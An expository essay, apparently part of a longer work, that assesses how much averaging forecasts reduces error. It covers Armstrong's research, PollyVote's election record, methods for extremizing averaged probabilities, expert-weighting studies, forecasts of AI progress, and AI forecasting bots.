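The typical component is an easy standard to beat, because few forecasters choose their method at random. Landefeld and Seskin's data include three surveys of firms' investment plans. The US Commerce Department's survey covered 13,000 firms and had a mean absolute error of 1.9%. The other two each covered fewer than 1,000 firms and had errors of 2.7% and 3.05%. Armstrong reports that averaging all three reduced the typical error by 20%, which implies an error of about 2.04%. Relying on the largest survey alone would have been more accurate, and its size was a good reason to trust it in advance.

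In Vandome's forecasts of the British economy, the average did slightly worse than its best component, with an error of 5.08% against 5.05% for the extrapolation model alone. In several other studies, the average beat its best component. Levine's two surveys of investment plans had errors of 4.0% and 4.4%, and their average had an error of 3.5%. Lobo's combinations of analysts' forecasts and extrapolations beat the better of the two at all four horizons. Blattberg and Hoch averaged a buyer's judgment and an econometric model at each of five companies, and the average always did better than either alone. Armstrong left that study out of his table because he could not convert its measure of fit into a reduction in error.

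Even an average that is more accurate than all its components may not be worth using. Brandt and Bessler forecast American hog prices one quarter ahead from 1976 to 1981, using six methods that included expert judgment, econometric models and extrapolation. The average of the six had a MAPE of 7.3% and was more accurate than any of them. Armstrong's text gives 9.5% as the error of the best component, but this must be the typical error, since a fall from 9.5% to 7.3% matches the 23.5% reduction in his table, the second largest of the 30. Yet Brandt and Bessler found that farmers should have ignored the forecasts and used the current market price. Armstrong reported this finding, and he thought it unlikely that any method would beat futures prices for commodities.

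### PollyVote

Armstrong later found much larger reductions in election forecasting. He founded PollyVote in 2004 with the political scientists Alfred Cuzán and Randall Jones. Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues tested its approach on the six elections from 1992 to 2012, forecasting the two-party popular vote on each of the 100 days before each election.

They first averaged within each of four methods, then took the simple average of the results as PollyVote's forecast. For polls, they took a seven-day average and used earlier elections to estimate the vote share that such a result usually led to. They averaged between six and 22 statistical models, depending on the year, and, from 2004, the predictions of 10 to 16 experts. The fourth method was a seven-day average of prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet on the candidates' vote shares.

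The table shows how much lower PollyVote's error was than each alternative's. A minus sign means that PollyVote had the larger error.

| Compared with | 1992 | 1996 | 2000 | 2004 | 2008 | 2012 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical poll | 61% | 73% | 52% | 77% | 14% | 77% | 59% |
| Typical model | 47% | 48% | 64% | 87% | 20% | 84% | 58% |
| Typical expert | n/a | n/a | n/a | 77% | 14% | 73% | 55% |
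| Betting market, daily price | 27% | −19% | −2% | 40% | −27% | 75% | 16% |
| Betting market, seven-day average | 27% | −32% | −19% | 24% | −30% | 74% | 7% |

Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues summarised these results as reductions of 16% to 59% and called them substantially greater than Armstrong's earlier figure. However, the comparison with polls overstates the benefit of averaging, because part of the 59% reduction comes from a statistical correction that converts poll results into expected votes. In 2008 this correction made the polls less accurate after the financial crisis moved opinion towards Obama, and the converted polls had 40% more error than the typical poll. A plain average of the same polls could not have had more error than the typical poll.

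The betting market was the hardest competitor to beat. PollyVote's error was only 7% lower than that of the market's seven-day average, and PollyVote was less accurate in three of the six elections. The overall reduction depends entirely on 2012, since PollyVote's error was on average 6% larger than the smoothed market's over the other five elections. But PollyVote predicted the winner of the popular vote on 97% of the 600 days, compared with 80% for the market's daily price.

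The gains are still large when measured against the typical error of the components in each average, which is a fairer comparison with the 12.5%. For the 2004, 2008 and 2012 elections, averaging two of the four methods reduced the error by 23%, averaging three by 37%, and averaging all four by 48%. The forecasts bracketed the result, with some too high and others too low, on 41% of days for two methods, 61% for three and 72% for four. The choice of methods mattered as well as their number. Combining models and polls, which often share data, reduced the error by 17%, the least of any pair, while combining models, experts and the market reduced it by 48% without the polls.

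Luck probably explains part of these reductions. If the four methods were equally accurate, a 48% reduction in RMSE would require almost no correlation between their errors (about 0.03). Economists' forecasts of growth, by comparison, have correlations of about 0.8. Forecasts of the same election by people who read the same polls are unlikely to be so independent. The test includes hundreds of daily forecasts but only three election results, and the error reduction can vary widely from one election to another. Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues calculated that averaging ten experts' predictions reduced the error by 4% in 1992, while averaging 15 experts' reduced it by 72% in 2000.

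Averaging tended to reduce the error more when the methods disagreed more. When the highest and lowest component forecasts were within one percentage point of each other, averaging did not reduce the error. When they were one to two points apart, it reduced the error by 6%, and when they were three to four points apart, by 48%. Forecasters can see this gap before the election, so it gives them some idea of how much averaging might help.

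### PollyVote's later record

Across the five elections from 2004 to 2020, PollyVote's average error over the last 100 days of the campaign was 0.8 percentage points. Its most accurate component, a set of surveys asking voters who they thought would win, had an average error of 1.2 points. Beating the best component by a third is more impressive than beating the typical one. But PollyVote added components before the 2012 and 2016 elections and reorganised them after 2016, so the 0.8 points doesn't come from a single method fixed in advance.

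The 2024 presidential election was the first after Armstrong's death. *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Graefe, 2024), published three weeks before the vote, gave Kamala Harris 50.8% of the two-party vote and a 65% chance of winning the popular vote. Donald Trump won the popular vote by 77,284,118 votes to 74,999,166, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which left Harris with about 49.2% of the two-party vote. PollyVote's error was therefore about 1.5 points, nearly twice its earlier average and about twice the error of a forecast of an exact tie.

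PollyVote's 2024 forecast was a modest failure. Graefe had described the outcome as a toss-up and warned that the polls might be overestimating Harris's lead. The polling averages in PollyVote had Harris ahead by about three points, so their error was more than two points, and averaging them with other methods removed about a third of it. Averaging also diluted some better forecasts. Brad Lockerbie's model, one of the components, gave Harris 49.1%, according to East Carolina University's *Dr. Lockerbie’s 2024 Presidential Election Forecast*, but nobody had a strong reason to pick that model beforehand.

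*An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a review for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, covers 611 polls from the last two weeks of the campaign, including polls for Congress and state governors. The average absolute error in the margin between the parties was 3.3 points, and the polls overstated the Democratic margin by 2.7 points on average. Because the polls shared that bias, averaging alone could have reduced the typical error by at most 18%. The same calculation gives a limit of 13% for 2020 and 40% for 2016. The polls erred in the same direction in all three elections, which Pasek and colleagues describe as historically rare. They also warn that shared biases can make aggregated forecasts look more certain than they are.

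### Later claims and the forecasting competitions

Armstrong's claims grew larger in his last decade. In 2015 he, Kesten Green and Graefe proposed a "Golden Rule of Forecasting", under which forecasters should be conservative by staying consistent with what is known about the situation and forecasting methods. They derived 28 guidelines from it, including advice to combine forecasts, and reported that ignoring a single guideline increased error by more than 40% on average. Armstrong and Green later included combining in their checklists for forecasters.

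The two-fifths figure is not comparable with the 12.5%. It is an average over many kinds of advice, most of which have nothing to do with combining, and it measures the increase in error from ignoring the advice, not the reduction from following it. If ignoring a guideline raises the error from 100 to 140, following it lowers the error from 140 to 100, a reduction of 29%.

The competitions run by Spyros Makridakis are a more independent test, because many teams forecast the same series and the organisers score them all in the same way. Armstrong's table already included the second competition, the M2. Averaging five experts' forecasts in the M2 reduced the MAPE from 16.5% to 13.4%. Averaging several versions of exponential smoothing, which extrapolates a series by giving more weight to recent data, reduced it only from 12.2% to 11.7%.

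Hibon and Evgeniou compared 14 methods on the 3,003 series of the M3 competition. They measured the risk of each strategy by how much error it added compared with picking the best method for each series. Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues report that picking a combination at random instead of a single method reduced this risk by 56%. That figure is larger than Armstrong's partly because it leaves out the error that even the best method makes.

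The M4 competition of 2018 used 100,000 series. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos reported that 12 of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations, which supports Armstrong's general advice. Their benchmark was an equally weighted average of three kinds of exponential smoothing. Its error was about 5% below the typical error of the three and less than 1% below that of the best one. The 5% reduction is close to the gain from averaging similar methods in the M2. The winning entry, which joined exponential smoothing to a neural network, had nearly 10% less error than the benchmark. The runner-up averaged several methods, using weights that a machine-learning algorithm learned from many series.

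The winner of the M5 competition, which involved forecasting sales at Walmart stores, went back to equal weights, but the models it averaged were machine-learning models. The competitions therefore support combining as a way to improve good forecasts. They give no reason to expect that averaging a few similar extrapolations will reduce error by 12.5%, and about 5% is a better guide in that case.

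## Combining the judgments of experts and crowds

Armstrong advised organizations to have several experts make important forecasts independently and to average the forecasts mechanically. Organizations often ask the best expert they can find or agree on a forecast in a meeting instead. Armstrong advised against both, and called his method "invariably more accurate" than a traditional meeting. He gave job interviews as an example. Members of an interview panel hear the same answers and then discuss the candidate, so their opinions add little to each other. In 1999 Huffcutt and Woehr found panel interviews less accurate than interviews by one person. Armstrong recommended having each interviewer meet the candidate alone and make a prediction, then averaging the predictions.

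The evidence for averaging people's judgments goes back to Gordon, who in 1924 asked 200 people to rank weights by lifting them. Individual rankings had an average correlation of 0.41 with the true order. Averaging the rankings of any five people raised this to 0.68, and averaging 50 raised it to 0.94. Stroop later found that averaging 50 estimates by the same person also helped, so part of the gain comes from cancelling the random errors one person makes between attempts.

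Winkler and Poses's 1993 study is closer to the decisions that organizations face. Physicians estimated the chances of survival of 231 patients in an intensive care unit. Winkler and Poses averaged the estimates within four groups (23 interns, four fellows, four attending physicians and four primary care physicians) and then averaged the groups. The Brier score was 12% lower for all four groups together than for one group. Each group's estimate was already an average, so this is a harder test than beating a single physician. As Armstrong describes the study, the interns together got a quarter of the weight, but a plain average of all 35 physicians would have given them about two-thirds. More experienced physicians were more accurate, so weighting the groups equally favoured the better judges.

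### Why averaged probabilities are too cautious

Averages of probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. Suppose half of a group knows enough to give an event a 90% chance, while the other half knows nothing and says 50%. The average is 70%, although everyone with relevant knowledge said 90%. Ungar, Mellers and colleagues (2012) use a similar example in *The Good Judgment Project* to argue for extremizing, which means moving the average away from 50%.

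The usual method is to convert the average to odds, raise the odds to a power, and convert the result back to a probability. A probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3. Squaring them gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. A power of about 2.6 would recover the informed half's 90%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give two reasons why averaged probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. The first is that the probability scale has ends. A person whose evidence justifies 95% can be too high by at most five points but too low by many more, so random errors pull the average toward the middle. Taking the median avoids this, and arguably so does averaging the logarithms of the odds, a form of what philosophers call geometric pooling. The second reason, which applies to all of these methods, is that sensible people stay nearer to 50%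 because they know they have seen only part of the evidence, but the group as a whole has seen more of it than any member.

In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017), Satopää illustrates the second cause with two doctors. One sees only a patient's scan and the other only a blood test, and each concludes that the patient has a 90% chance of being healthy. Any kind of average gives 90%, but someone who saw both results should be more confident than that. How much more depends on how common good health is among such patients. If the two tests are independent given the patient's true condition, the combined odds are the product of the doctors' odds divided by the odds before any test. If half of such patients are healthy, the combined odds are 81 to 1, or almost 99%, and if 80% are healthy, the combined probability is about 95%.

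If 95% of such patients are healthy, however, both tests slightly lowered the probability that the patient is healthy, and the combined probability is 81%. The average should therefore move away from the starting probability, which need not be 50%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2022) credits this refinement to two earlier papers.

Numerical forecasts have the same problem, as Satopää and Ungar (2015) showed in a paper that cites Armstrong's chapter. Suppose sales normally average 100 units. One forecaster learns that a new customer will buy ten more, another learns the same about a different customer, and each predicts 110. Someone with both pieces of news should predict 120, but any average of the two forecasts is 110. Doubling the average's distance from 100 corrects this. But if both forecasters had heard about the same customer, 110 would be right and doubling would count the news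 twice. If each forecaster has one shared and one private piece of news, and the three pieces are independent and equally variable, the best multiplier for the distance is 4/3.

This shows that when people hold different evidence, as Armstrong recommended, averaging their forecasts captures only part of the possible gain in accuracy. That is consistent with his claim that the average is at least as accurate as the typical forecast.

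### When extremizing backfires

Extremizing makes a forecast worse if the group was already confident enough. Moving a forecast from 70% to 84% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 77% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. If they happen 60% of the time because the group is overconfident, the expected score worsens from 0.25 to 0.30. Lichtendahl and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, showed that the best correction sometimes makes the forecast less extreme.

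The other danger is that forecasters share evidence. In the model in Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar's *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, the best amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Ungar and colleagues gave exchange rates as a case where experts know little more than an ordinary reader of the financial press, so there is little private knowledge to recover. By contrast, somebody usually knows much more than most people about an election in an obscure country.

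The forecasts alone do not show how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Ungar and colleagues suggested that if everyone gives the same probability, it may be best to leave it alone. Satopää's doctors also agree, yet their forecast should usually change. Whether to adjust the forecast depends on whether people agree because they read the same report or because separate evidence led them to the same conclusion. Armstrong similarly wrote that close agreement among dissimilar methods should increase confidence. He also warned that methods can agree and still be inaccurate, as when experts predict which job applicants will succeed.

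Forecasters estimate the power from earlier questions, so, like estimated weights, it can be wrong for new ones. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) limited this risk with a single-parameter formula, which they applied to data from more than 1,300 experts.

### The Good Judgment Project

The largest early test of these ideas was a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, began in 2011. Five university-based groups competed to give the best probabilities on geopolitical questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led from the University of Pennsylvania, won the first two years. It recruited more than 2,000 people in the first year and randomly assigned them to work alone, in teams or in prediction markets,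 with or without a short training course.

Ungar and colleagues tried three changes to the simple average of these forecasts. They gave more weight to people who scored well on tests of intelligence, political knowledge and numeracy. They reduced the weight of older forecasts over a couple of days. And they extremized the result, using powers of 3 to 4, which would turn 70% into 93% to 97%. Extremizing helped most and the test-based weights helped least. All three changes together gave the lowest error, and applying them to the teams' forecasts beat the prediction markets, though the size of the gains appears only in charts. Extremizing each person's forecast before averaging worked poorly, partly because forecasts of 0% and 100% have infinite log odds. The plain median came a close second to averaging first and extremizing afterwards.

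The weak effect of the test scores supports Armstrong's preference for equal weights, as does the finding that people's ratings of their own expertise were only marginally useful. Past accuracy was a much better guide. After the first year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into five elite teams of 12. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the average scores of individual members in the second year. It uses a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, on which a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

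| Second-year group | First week of question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite teams of superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters didn't fall back toward the average in the second year, as they should have if luck had put them at the top in the first. Some of their lead may have come from working with each other, since the project selected them and teamed them up at the same time. Still, they had the kind of track record that Armstrong required for unequal weights. The tournament's forecasters answered dozens of questions a year and learned the outcomes, much as forecasters of company earnings and weather do. According to *Forecasting forecaster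 accuracy* (2021), the project later developed weighted averages that relied more on the superforecasters' judgments.

The teams' success is harder to reconcile with Armstrong's warning about meetings. Members discussed the questions, so their forecasts were not independent, yet they were more accurate than those of people working alone, both individually and when averaged. But instead of holding traditional meetings, members posted reasons and news articles on a website at different times, which limited the influence of senior or talkative people. Each member then gave a separate forecast, and an algorithm combined them. The firemen in Rowse, Gustafson and Ludke's experiment, by contrast, had to agree on one answer. Ungar and colleagues did not test face-to-face teams, but their results suggest that sharing evidence is useful if people still forecast separately afterwards.

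### Selecting and testing experts

In 2014, Mannes, Soll and Larrick proposed a simpler way to use past accuracy. They ranked people by a sign of ability, such as accuracy on recent questions, and averaged the judgments of the top few, typically five, with equal weights. They found this worked well in a wider range of settings than either averaging everyone or trusting the top-ranked person.

The formula for averaging correlated forecasts shows why such a small crowd can be enough. If errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best five out of 20 will beat the full group when their individual MSEs are at least 12.5% below the group's average. At a correlation of 0.8, they need to be only 3.6% better, because the other 15 forecasts add little. But it is hard to identify the better forecasters in advance, and when Elliott tried selecting economists this way, averaging everyone was more often the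 best choice.

Selection of this kind fits Armstrong's advice well. He cited a 1990 study by Makridakis in which the extrapolation methods that did best in one set of tests also tended to do best later. He guessed that the ideal lay between weighting all methods equally and relying entirely on the one that had tested best, which is where a selected crowd falls.

Nobody has a track record on many important questions, because the events are rare or far off. The mathematician Roger Cooke therefore tests the experts first. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for about ten quantities from their field whose true values the researchers know. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the true values about as often as they should. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) compared methods across 49 such studies with 530 experts,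 on subjects including ice sheets and volcanic eruptions. Only 26% of the experts passed a standard statistical test of whether their ranges were accurate.

| Method | Studies in which the combined ranges failed the test | Typical relative error of the central estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance weights on experts' distributions | 3 of 49 | 0.38 |
| Equal weights on experts' distributions | 2 of 49 | 0.43 |
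| Simple average of experts' percentiles | 28 of 49 | 0.63 |

The last column is a geometric mean, so a few enormous errors don't dominate it. Performance weights had about 12% less error than equal weights, a modest gain, and they had the best overall score for accuracy and narrowness in 40 of the 49 studies. That score overstates their advantage, because the studies used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. With so few questions per study, luck also affects which experts get more weight. Cooke's method meets Armstrong's condition in principle, since the test questions supply the missing track record, but a dozen answers is rather little to judge an expert by.

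Combining the experts' whole distributions instead of averaging their central estimates brought the bigger improvement, lowering the typical error from 0.63 to 0.43. The problem with a simple average is clearest when experts disagree by orders of magnitude. If three experts estimate 1, 2 and 300, the average is 101, which is far from all three estimates, whereas Armstrong's trimmed mean would be 2.

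Cooke's results do count against one of Armstrong's suggestions. To get a prediction interval for sales, Armstrong proposed asking several experts for 95% intervals and averaging them. Suppose one expert's interval is 0 to 10 and another's is 90 to 100. The averaged interval is 45 to 55, which is as narrow as either one and does not reflect their disagreement. Cooke found this kind of overconfidence in more than half of the studies. Armstrong's chapter also describes a better method, from experiments Plous published in 1995. Three or four people worked alone, and Plous took the lowest and highest limits any of them gave. The resulting intervals were only slightly overconfident.

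### Forecasts about AI

Forecasts of AI progress show that a whole crowd can make the same mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. In the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the group medians were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. This is a large gain, but the medians did not beat simple extrapolation of trends.

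Both groups underestimated how well AI systems would do on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results the systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
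| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Averaging the two groups' forecasts would have helped only by moving the superforecasters' toward the experts', which were also too low. Extremizing would have made the forecasts worse, since squaring the odds turns the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad into less than 0.1%.

The tournament's forecasts of green technology were wrong in the opposite direction, and they show the arithmetic of averaging more plainly. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The two medians were too low by $3 and $4, and their average was too low by $3.50, the same as the typical error. More forecasters with the same optimism would not have reduced that error. The tournament's results suggest that adding trend extrapolation,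 a different method, might have.

The same caution applies to the institute's newer surveys. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming the panel does reach that agreement, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The similar dates are weak evidence that either is right, because both groups follow the same public evidence and both groups' earlier forecasts were too low.

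One short-term forecast in the survey already looked low by the time the survey closed. Panelists predicted the length of the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On May 8 the evaluator METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the rise both groups expected by the end of the year had happened within three weeks.

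### Forecasts by AI

People who build AI forecasting systems have also taken up averaging. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) collects 11 analyses by Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI "bots". Of the winning bot-makers surveyed after its autumn 2025 tournament, 86% combined several forecasts per question. That figure alone does not prove that combining made them win, but several entrants reported worse results when they cut the number of forecasts to save money.

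The choice of components seems to matter for bots much as it does for economists. The review recommends combining three to seven runs from different families of models. The forecasting company Mantic's best experimental combination used four models. It included Grok 4 and a specially trained open model because their errors were less correlated with the others'. In Metaculus's small tests, asking one model to play several characters and averaging the answers brought little or no improvement. This is what we would expect from Armstrong's first principle, since a model has the same training and blind spots whichever character it plays.

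Bot-makers also adjust the final probability, often with Platt scaling, which fits a straight line between the log odds of past forecasts and the outcomes. If the line passes through zero, this amounts to raising the odds to a power, and the fitted power determines whether forecasts become more or less extreme. On Metaculus's yes-or-no questions, Platt scaling improved the bots' Brier score by 0.016. In another test on 177 past questions, it lowered a language model's score from 0.0999 to 0.0934, just below the human crowd's 0.0952. That comparison was unfair because the human forecasts did not get the same adjustment.

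Comparisons can be unfair to AI as well. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of language models, and the best model had 0.101. A reader commenting on the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the human figure was a crowd's median, while the model made a single forecast. Averaging may therefore explain some of the human lead, but probably not all of it, because a team of Metaculus's best human forecasters also beat a team of the best bots in each of four quarterly tournaments.

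Bots sometimes all make the same mistake, such as mistaking an open question for a settled one and giving a near-certain answer. Averaging cannot correct this, but many winning bot-makers limit the damage by keeping their forecasts from getting too close to 0% or 100%. Among the winners, those who did this tended to score higher.
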